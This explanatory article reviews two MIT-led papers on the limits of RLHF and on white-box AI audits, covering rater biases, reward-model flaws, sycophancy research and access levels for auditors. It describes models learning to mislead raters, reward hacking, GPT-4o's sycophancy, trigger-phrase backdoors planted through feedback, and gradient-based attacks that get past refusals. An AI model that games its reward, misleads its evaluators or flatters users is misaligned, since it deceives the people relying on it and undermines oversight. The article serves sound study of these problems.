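# The limits of RLHF and the case for white-box AI audits: two MIT-led arguments

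## The two papers, and what RLHF and AI audits are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems towards goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as being helpful in conversation. People judge samples of a model's output, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to produce output that the second predicts people will rate highly. In 2023 this was the standard way of turning language models, which at first only continue text, into chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system, or of its developer, against stated criteria. Outsiders conduct most of the audits discussed here, and what they can find depends on what the developer lets them see.

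Two MIT-led papers link these subjects. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) catalogued the ways RLHF can go wrong and asked developers to disclose how they use it. Half a year later, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors cannot examine a model rigorously if they can only send it inputs and read its outputs.

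### Authors and history

Stephen Casper was a central writer of both papers. He was then a doctoral student in the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, according to a contributor profile, SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025). He is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School. Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs the MIT group and supervised Casper's doctorate. He writes on his own page that the group studies the internals of AI systems, learning from human feedback and the social structures needed to oversee AI, which are roughly the subjects of the two papers. He is listed last on both and had a supporting role, according to the contribution notes, advising on the RLHF paper and giving "high-level feedback and guidance" on the audit paper.

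Both MIT-led papers involved people from other institutions. The RLHF paper has 32 authors, with Casper and Xander Davies as its central writers. The Harvard AI Safety Team and a sister group at MIT helped make the work possible. The audit paper has 21 authors, nine of whom gave an MIT affiliation. Of the other twelve, three were at Harvard, including Carson Ezell, who was a central writer with Casper. Another three were at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and so has an interest in how much access testers get. Only four people are authors on both papers: Casper, Hadfield-Menell, Jérémy Scheurer and David Krueger.

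The RLHF paper, a survey that draws on more than 250 earlier papers, first appeared online in July 2023. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that December, and the authors presented it as a poster in 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The audit paper went online in January 2024, and its authors presented it that June in Rio de Janeiro at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The Algorithmic Alignment Group lists later work in the same line, including a 2025 paper on evaluating models by tampering with them.

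### RLHF in three steps

RLHF starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text from the internet. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written π. It assigns a probability to each action it might take, which for a chatbot is each answer it might give.

The developer begins by collecting judgements. The model produces examples and people give feedback on them, a process that Casper, Davies and colleagues write as

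y = f(h, x, ε)

where x is an example drawn from the model, h is the human, ε is random noise and y is the feedback. Feedback can be a rating, a correction or a written comment, but the commonest kind is a choice between two answers to the same prompt. The authors think the formula is wrong, and an appendix explains why. Real feedback comes from many people instead of one h, those people may see only part of what the model did, and the same person judges differently in different circumstances. Researchers nonetheless usually model the process this way.

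Next comes the reward model, r̂, which reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The hat marks an estimate: r itself, whatever people actually value, is out of reach. As the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, the reward model is typically a small network on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model. The raters gave choices, though, and the reward model has to give scores, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

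P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50 times in 100, and a gap of 3 would give about 95. To fit the model, the developer works backwards from the raters' actual choices, adjusting r̂ to make those choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters picked A, the fit pushes the gap towards 1. Only the gap affects the prediction, so scores of 12 and 11 predict the same choices as 2 and 1.

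Then the developer trains the policy to produce answers that r̂ scores highly, while charging it for drifting away from where it started. The quantity to maximise is

average of r̂(answer) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has drifted from π₀. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the new policy than under π₀. β sets how heavily this drift is penalized. Without such a penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

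*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), which traces the recipe to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, gives an exact solution to this objective. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r̂/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model is equally likely to give either of the same two answers, the ideal policy gives A 73% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 0.5, and almost always when β is 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns a moderate preference among raters into a near-certainty in the model. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

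Developers can run the three steps together, but with language models they usually run them one after another. They also usually collect new judgements from the raters after some training, because by then the policy's answers differ from those the reward model learned from.

### Why RLHF was attractive

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function that someone has written by hand, and people are bad at writing them. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what the right reward function would be for a household robot or a car in a busy city. Even in simple games, some trained systems quit early to avoid negative rewards. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure in ways the designers did not want.

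Developers could instead have people demonstrate good behaviour and train the system to infer the demonstrators' goals. That requires people who can do the task well, and the system struggles to outperform them. Comparing two attempts is much easier than producing a good one. A rater can recognise the better of two summaries, or two backflips, without being able to write or perform either. Once trained, the reward model can also score any number of new answers without a human present.

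RLHF was first known as "preference-based reinforcement learning", which two groups independently introduced in 2011, as Kaufmann and colleagues recount. Christiano's team still used that name in 2017, and "RLHF" came into use in the early 2020s. Christiano has since described it as a "basic solution", something to get working before researchers take on harder alignment problems. In the post announcing their survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, Casper and his co-authors complained that RLHF had instead become more prominent for making models capable than for making them safe.

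Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people now use the term "RLHF" loosely for several overlapping methods, including some that skip the reward model and train directly on the raters' choices. Casper, Davies and colleagues use it only for methods that have a reward model. This affects what their criticisms cover, since some of the problems they list are specific to the reward model and others would remain without it.

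### AI audits and the five levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues define AI audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by checking how well models and methods meet specific criteria. An audit may find faults for the developer to fix, give regulators information they can trust, or lead a company to keep better records because it knows someone will read them. The authors also see audits as a compromise between keeping a powerful model completely secret, which is the most secure option but rules out outside scrutiny, and publishing it, which allows every kind of scrutiny but also lets anyone misuse it.

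Academic researchers had long evaluated AI systems, mostly ones whose parameters, data and methods were open. When the leading companies stopped publishing these details, outsiders came to depend on whatever the companies chose to offer. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outsiders could only query the models and read limited documents such as "model cards", which briefly summarize a model and its testing. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that Anthropic had given METR, an independent evaluator, access to its internal systems comparable to its own employees'. It is less clear whether auditors can use such access well. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*), reported that AI systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

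A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. Gradients measure how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the result. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. An attack here is an input designed to make the system fail. The table of access levels follows the scheme of Casper, Ezell and colleagues.

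| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs, nothing more | Run test sets; try attacks written by hand, found by trial and error or carried over from another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities of output words | All of the above, plus attacks guided by those probabilities |
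| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model's internals, run indirectly, with no way to copy the weights | All of the above, plus gradient-guided attacks, attacks on internal representations, study of the model's inner workings, and fine-tuning |
| White-box | The full model: weights, activations, gradients, fine-tuning | All of the above, plus copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Information about development and deployment: data, code, documents, internal test results | Check methods and data, use the developer's code, and aim new tests at what the developer left untested |

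Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison. With black-box access, the auditor can ask in a hundred different ways and count the refusals. Grey-box access might also show that a compliant answer was almost as probable as a refusal. With white-box access, de facto or full, the auditor can use gradients to search for a prompt that gets past the refusal, or fine-tune the model on a few examples to see whether it already contained the knowledge. Outside-the-box access could show whether the recipe was in the training data and what the company's own testers had found.

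De facto white-box access differs from full white-box access only in that the auditor cannot take a copy of the weights. A developer can therefore accept nearly the whole technical case for deeper access without handing over its most valuable file. Outside-the-box access is a separate category that covers information such as who rated the training examples, which an auditor with all the weights may not know. Documents alone, however, don't let an auditor query the model.

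### Why criticism of RLHF led to a demand for access

RLHF trains a model to produce answers that human raters approve of, but raters can approve of answers that aren't beneficial. If a rater cannot tell a persuasive wrong answer from a right one, both earn the same reward. Casper, Davies and colleagues conclude that RLHF demands special caution, because many of its failures will tend to be "ones that humans struggle to notice". More testing with human judges does not solve this problem. Developers usually check a reward model by training a policy on it and having people judge the results. This check also relies on human approval, so the testers may well miss the same errors the raters missed.

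They propose disclosure and auditing. Companies that use RLHF in high-stakes systems should, they argue, tell the public or auditors how they chose their raters, how they trained and tested the reward model, and what went wrong in testing. If publishing these details would help others copy a dangerous system, companies could disclose them privately to auditors.

This leaves open what an auditor has to be able to see. An auditor who can only read outputs is in much the same position as the raters were, though with more time and more suspicion. Casper, Ezell and colleagues take up this question, and they cite the RLHF paper when they discuss records of development. An auditor who learns from such records that a model's raters were an unrepresentative group can look for the biases that group is likely to have passed on.

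The two arguments are connected, but neither strictly follows from the other. Most of the case for seeing weights and gradients would apply equally to a model never trained with RLHF, and the case for disclosure is nearly as general. When a reader of *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* objected that nothing in its argument for transparency was specific to RLHF, the reply was that this was true of transparency's core advantages, but that some of the items to disclose were specific to the method.

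*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a later paper by researchers at Anthropic, describes an exercise that combines the two concerns. One team secretly trained a model to do whatever RLHF reward models rate highly, even where the ratings are flawed, and four other teams tried to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. The exercise tested a single model that had been deliberately given the flaw. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result does not show which an auditor needs more.

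Both papers reach milder conclusions than their titles might suggest. Casper, Davies and colleagues call RLHF useful but warn against relying on it without other safeguards that have different weaknesses. They list 23 problems and class 13 as tractable, meaning that better RLHF could solve them. They class the other 10 as fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp and that better practice can ease even the fundamental problems. They regard one of the 10, the impossibility of representing a diverse society with a single reward function, as a limit of AI alignment in general.

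Casper, Ezell and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit's result without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. They also conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone, so audits should come with more access "when higher levels of scrutiny are desired". That condition leaves room for black-box audits where the stakes are low. The researchers consider the deeper access necessary for a rigorous audit, but not sufficient, because auditors with full access to the model can still do a poor job if they are short of money, depend on the developer's goodwill or work with immature tools.

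## Human feedback: what raters can and cannot judge

Ten of the 23 problems in the RLHF paper concern the human feedback itself. Casper and colleagues think companies could solve six of them by choosing raters better, checking their work and showing them more information. They class the other four as fundamental. Some tasks are too hard for people to judge, they will mistake some wrong answers for right ones, good data costs more than bad data, and more informative judgements take more effort to give.

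### Who the raters are and how they go wrong

A company that uses RLHF has to decide whose approval counts. In 2022 OpenAI reported that about half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34. At Anthropic, 68% of the raters were white. OpenAI also picked raters for their agreement with its own researchers. Other researchers later found that ChatGPT models had become more politically biased after RLHF. Casper and colleagues mention the choice of raters when discussing this finding, but say the exact cause is unclear. The raters' instructions are another arbitrary choice, and in 2023 there was no public research on how their wording affects the ratings.

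Companies often pay raters per example, which encourages them to rush and make mistakes. Raters can share the same mistakes, and these don't cancel out over many ratings as random ones mostly would. For instance, raters asked to pick text that satisfies a set of constraints may drift towards evasive answers, presumably because an answer that says little breaks no rules. Some raters hand the work to a chatbot, so their ratings are no longer human judgments. Others hold harmful opinions, and a model trained on their approval can learn to pander to them, which is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

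A rater could also sabotage the model. Anthropic let its raters talk to the model about anything they liked. A malicious rater could repeatedly bring up a trigger phrase and prefer the harmful answer each time, so that the finished model behaves normally until somebody types the phrase. Nobody knew in 2023 how feasible this was against RLHF, but a similar attack had worked, with very few poisoned examples, on models trained to follow instructions.

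### What raters see

Even careful, honest raters make mistakes when they cannot see what matters. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used RLHF to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The raters saw only two-dimensional images, in which a hand in front of the object looked the same as a hand reaching it, so the hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object. Casper and colleagues call this problem partial observability and class it as tractable because developers can show raters everything the model observes, though perhaps not in a form that is easy to understand. A rater who has one minute to read a long document has much the same problem as one who sees only part of it.

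The usual formula for feedback, y = f(h, x, ε), has no place for any of this. An appendix to the RLHF paper replaces it with three lines, given here in slightly simpler notation:

h₁, h₂ ~ ΔH

x ~ s(π, h₁, c₁)

y = f(v(π, x), h₂, c₂)

Each new term repairs a particular omission:

- ΔH is a distribution over people, or over groups who give feedback together. It replaces the single human h, so the feedback now depends on whom the company hired.
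- s is the process that produces the example, and h₁ is a person who takes part in it. In the old formula examples come from the model alone. Here someone can steer the conversation, as the saboteur with the trigger phrase does, or supply text that the model never wrote.
- c₁ and c₂ are the circumstances in which people produce and judge examples. They allow for the same person judging differently on different days.
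- v turns the example into what the rater h₂ actually sees, such as the flat picture of the robotic hand. It depends on the model π as well as on x because a rater could also see more than the output, for instance with tools that display the model's inner workings.

The new model has no noise term ε. Disagreement that developers usually write off as noise comes instead from differences between people and circumstances. The model also drops the assumption that each person's judgements follow some fixed reward function. However, it describes the difficulty more than it solves it, because it doesn't include a method for inferring what people value from the feedback y. The paper leaves that to future research.

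### What a comparison leaves out

Even a well-informed rater who chooses between two answers cannot directly convey how much better the winner is. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of action. Kind A is always worth 1, and raters always recognise this. Kind B is worth 10, but raters recognise this in only 40% of cases and judge it to be worth 0 in the rest. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, even though the raters' own valuations of B average 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, four times the value of A.

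The later steps of RLHF make this worse. The Bradley-Terry rule converts a 60–40 split into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of A. Training then penalises drift from the starting model, with weight β. If the starting model is equally likely to choose A or B, the ideal policy chooses A 60% of the time when β is 1, and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. Hiring more raters would not help, because a million comparisons would only confirm the 60%. The result would also be the same if B were worth 1,000, because training on comparisons favours whatever does well in the median case, even when something else does much better on average.

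Scores out of ten would have put B ahead, but scores have their own problems, as do the other alternatives the paper reviews.

| Feedback | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Quick and easy | Leaves out how strong the preference is |
| Numerical score | Expresses strength | Takes more thought; raters use the scale differently, and the order of examples sways them |
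| Label from a fixed list | Little effort | Misleads if the right label is not on the list |
| Correction | Shows what a better answer looks like | High effort; depends on the rater's skill |
| Written comment | Carries the most information | Hard to turn into a reward; wording is imprecise and varies between cultures |

A fixed budget forces similar choices. Long conversations take longer to judge, so a company can buy ratings of many short ones or a few long ones, and either way the model is likely to be less well trained for long conversations. Raters' conversations also may not resemble those of the eventual users. The cheapest ratings come from the product's own users, and the authors warned in 2023 that companies would be tempted to use them, at the risk of biased or even poisoned data.

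### Tasks too hard to judge, and answers that mislead

More time and better pay do not help a rater who cannot do the task. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues had people check summaries written by a language model. Casper and colleagues report that the checkers missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In another 2022 experiment, people overlooked security holes in code that an AI assistant had helped to write. The miss rates are specific to the models and tasks of that time, but the problem is called fundamental because, as models become more capable, more of their work will be beyond what a rater can check.

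Because RLHF rewards approval, it can also push a model towards errors that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using experiments meant to follow ordinary practice. They trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on the preferences of visitors to a chatbot-comparison site and one trained on human judgements of this task. For programming, they had too few judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people check a program with about two simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

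They then hired 35 freelancers to judge answers and 10 students to judge programs, with 250 problems for each task. The freelancers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes per program. None knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after RLHF | Share of all judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
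|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The outputs were correct barely more often than before training. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The students put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on the programs written after training and writing slightly more tests. The trained models invented more convincing statistics and wrote tangled programs that were wrong but passed every test the students tried.

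These results have not held up well as evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the training code and found that it had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. (Micah Carroll also co-wrote the original paper.) In about 86–88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained and could only guess. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could only reward what sounded good. When the three researchers supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, RLHF raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

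The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot fully explain the result. They also found fewer cuts in the programming task, and would be "somewhat surprised" if these explained most of the effect there. Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. They argued that such cuts are common in practice and that they had withheld the passages on purpose, to imitate supervisors without time to check long documents.

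The question-answering results are therefore best read as a case of partial observability. They show what RLHF can do when neither the model nor its judge has the facts. Supplying the facts helped a great deal, which fits the RLHF paper's classification of this problem as tractable. The results are much weaker evidence for the fundamental problem, which is that answers will fool raters who do have the facts.

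### When ChatGPT's users became the raters

ChatGPT had this problem with free user ratings in spring 2025, when it had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

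OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. The company had made several changes to the model, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Before the release, users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and it did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, though none of those tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

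The trial could hardly have caught the problem, since it relied on approval from the same kind of people whose approval had helped cause it. But the episode is limited evidence about RLHF in general. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier chats, and called its diagnosis an early assessment. Its account also suggests that a different reward had been keeping sycophancy down. Someone rating an answer to their own question is also in a different position from a paid rater.

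In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that feedback from people who wrote the prompt themselves produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. They reason that a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it, and that a rater who is also the user always shares it. They have not tested the conjecture.

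### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when training on a reward model makes sycophancy worse. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the probability that the starting model agrees with it. For the ideal policy, in the notation used earlier,

change in probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r̂/β) over answers that agree, m₀ is the same average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time and agreeing answers score half a point more than corrections. After training it agrees 29% of the time if β is 1, and 97% of the time if β is 0.1. If corrections score higher, the same pressure makes the model less sycophantic. If p is zero, nothing changes. The reward can amplify a tendency that the starting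 model has, but in this idealised account it cannot create one.

Reward models sometimes give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake than to replies that correct it. The researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average, while the correcting replies scored higher on the rest.

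The RLHF paper noted that pretrained models can be sycophantic and that it was unclear how much RLHF contributes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at successive stages of training. It found two behaviours with different origins. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to a claim placed in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But when a user objected after they had answered, those models largely kept to their answer, while every version with further training gave in more often. This change was already visible after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example conversations before they use any preference data.

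Counting changed answers can hide this. A model switches only when the user's claim moves it by more than its own answer's lead, and further training made those leads two to twenty times as large. The trained models could therefore look more resistant to a suggestion in the question simply because their leads were larger. When the user suggested a wrong answer at the start of a conversation, the trained models still adopted it on 12–52% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. When the user suggested it after they had replied, they adopted it on 61–100%.

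*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using three sycophancy tests on three open models. Each model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It may still be partly responsible for the earlier sycophancy, because larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. The models tested were also small, and their developers used methods without a reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the RLHF paper does not count as RLHF.

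*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on OLMo 3 7B, one of the same models. The study challenged the model's correct answers to 1,000 factual questions with 11 kinds of objection, and the model gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. On another model, Tülu 3, both studies found that DPO slightly reduced giving in, so the effect seems to depend more on the preference data than on preference training itself.

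The OLMo data came from other AI models, and in half of it no one had judged the individual answers. A large model wrote every preferred answer and a small one every rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model's would be better. But the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on this half alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the figure fell to 0.6%. Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. In the full set of about 260,000 pairs, they found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and the model did not wrongly back down in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that a tracing tool linked most closely to the behaviour made little difference.

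## The reward model: one score standing in for human values

Even if every rating were honest and well informed, the reward model could still score answers wrongly. It reduces everything raters care about to one number per answer, it has to score answers unlike any that people rated, and training then favours whatever it overrates. Casper and colleagues list five problems at this stage, and they class four as fundamental and the fifth, the difficulty of testing a reward model, as tractable.

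### When raters disagree

A reward function always gives the same answer the same value, but people's preferences change, so Casper and colleagues question whether one can represent even a single person's values. The problem is easier to measure with many raters. In three projects they cite, raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. If people split in the same proportion on every pair of answers, 63% agreement would mean a split of about 75 to 25, and 77% a split of about 87 to 13.

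*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how the usual Bradley-Terry fit handles such disagreement. Its term for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was, is "hidden context". Given unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of answers, the fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers.

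Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. Casper and colleagues write that "the majority wins" when preferences differ, which is true of two answers but not always of three. A would win if the data didn't include C, even though nobody ranks C first. Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretended to like B least, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win.

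Sometimes no ranking fits the majority's choices. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A reward model fitted to these preferences gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general assumptions about preferences, such cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows.

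Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the method works if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. The scores then rank answers by their average value to raters. Their example of failure is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This benefits most users slightly but badly hurts poorer students. The researchers prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always avoid such results. They add that maximising average value is also risky because it gives more weight to people with the most extreme preferences.

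A real reward model cannot score every answer freely, and this can make its rankings worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues that when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the Bradley-Terry fit can rank one answer below another even if every rater prefers the first.

### Different rewards that fit the same ratings

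Even if all raters agreed, several reward functions could fit their ratings, however many there were, and still give different scores to answers that nobody rated. Suppose the longer answers in the training data are always better because they contain more information. A reward model that scores length then predicts the ratings as well as one that scores information. The difference appears only when the trained model starts to pad its answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report seeing this in their experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

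*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) showed how far two equally accurate reward models can diverge. The researchers built one on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.2, both small open models, and trained them on comparisons from the same pool. The Qwen-based one needed 3,000 comparisons and the Llama-based one 20,000, but both picked the better answer in 79.8% of the pairs held back for testing. The researchers used each reward model to train a Qwen model and a Llama model, then asked the trained models both ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that do not exist.

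| Trained model | Reward model | Invented details about non-existent things | Left factual questions unanswered | Answered factual questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | None yet | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 30% | 98% | 2% |

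The Qwen-based reward model gave high scores to confident detail. Training with it changed the models less than their answers might suggest, because they already invented details most of the time. The Llama-based reward model gave high scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look the answer up. Training with it changed behaviour drastically, and one model almost stopped answering factual questions. Human disagreement did not cause these results, because two larger reward models had supplied all the preferences.

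### What the proofs about reward hacking show

If a reward model is wrong somewhere, training can exploit the error. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the two rooms are worth more. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, a higher score can never mean a lower true reward, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it.

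Randomness makes even the better proxy hackable. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.6, and does nothing else, earns 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen earns 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a system can choose among all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

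The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A chatbot with a length limit fits these assumptions fairly well because it can produce only finitely many texts, it picks words at random according to probabilities, and the current situation can include the whole conversation so far. But the theorem proves only that some change would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. That change may be tiny, or training may never find it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects it as clearly too restrictive.

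In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a more alarming conclusion from stronger assumptions. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and has a machine maximize a fixed proxy that includes only some of them. If changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute can fall very low, then maximizing any such proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start. The loss can be arbitrarily large.

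One of their examples is a recommender system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If each starts at 5, the total is 20. If no attribute can go below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, so the total falls to about 14.1. The unlimited loss in the theorem would occur only if the omitted attributes could keep falling.

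Casper and colleagues call the conditions of this proof mild, but that seems generous for chatbots. Limited length does force trade-offs in an answer, but a reward model scores the whole answer and may not ignore any attribute completely. Even when it does ignore one, training does not necessarily make things worse. Neither of Wang and colleagues' reward models clearly distinguished answers that repeated a user's mistake from answers that did not, yet the trained models became no more sycophantic. The KL penalty also keeps training well short of the extreme that the theorem describes. The assumptions fit much better for a system that keeps reshaping its surroundings. For such systems, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can get steady improvement by updating the proxy as conditions change, provided the system wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than people can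 respond.

### How much optimisation is too much

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, measured when optimisation starts to do harm. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the raters, and its scores counted as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each one. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

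true reward = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's own reward counts as zero. The constants α and β come from fitting the data, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty weight in earlier formulas. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives:

| d | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 5 | 7.4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
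| True reward | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0 | −1.51 |

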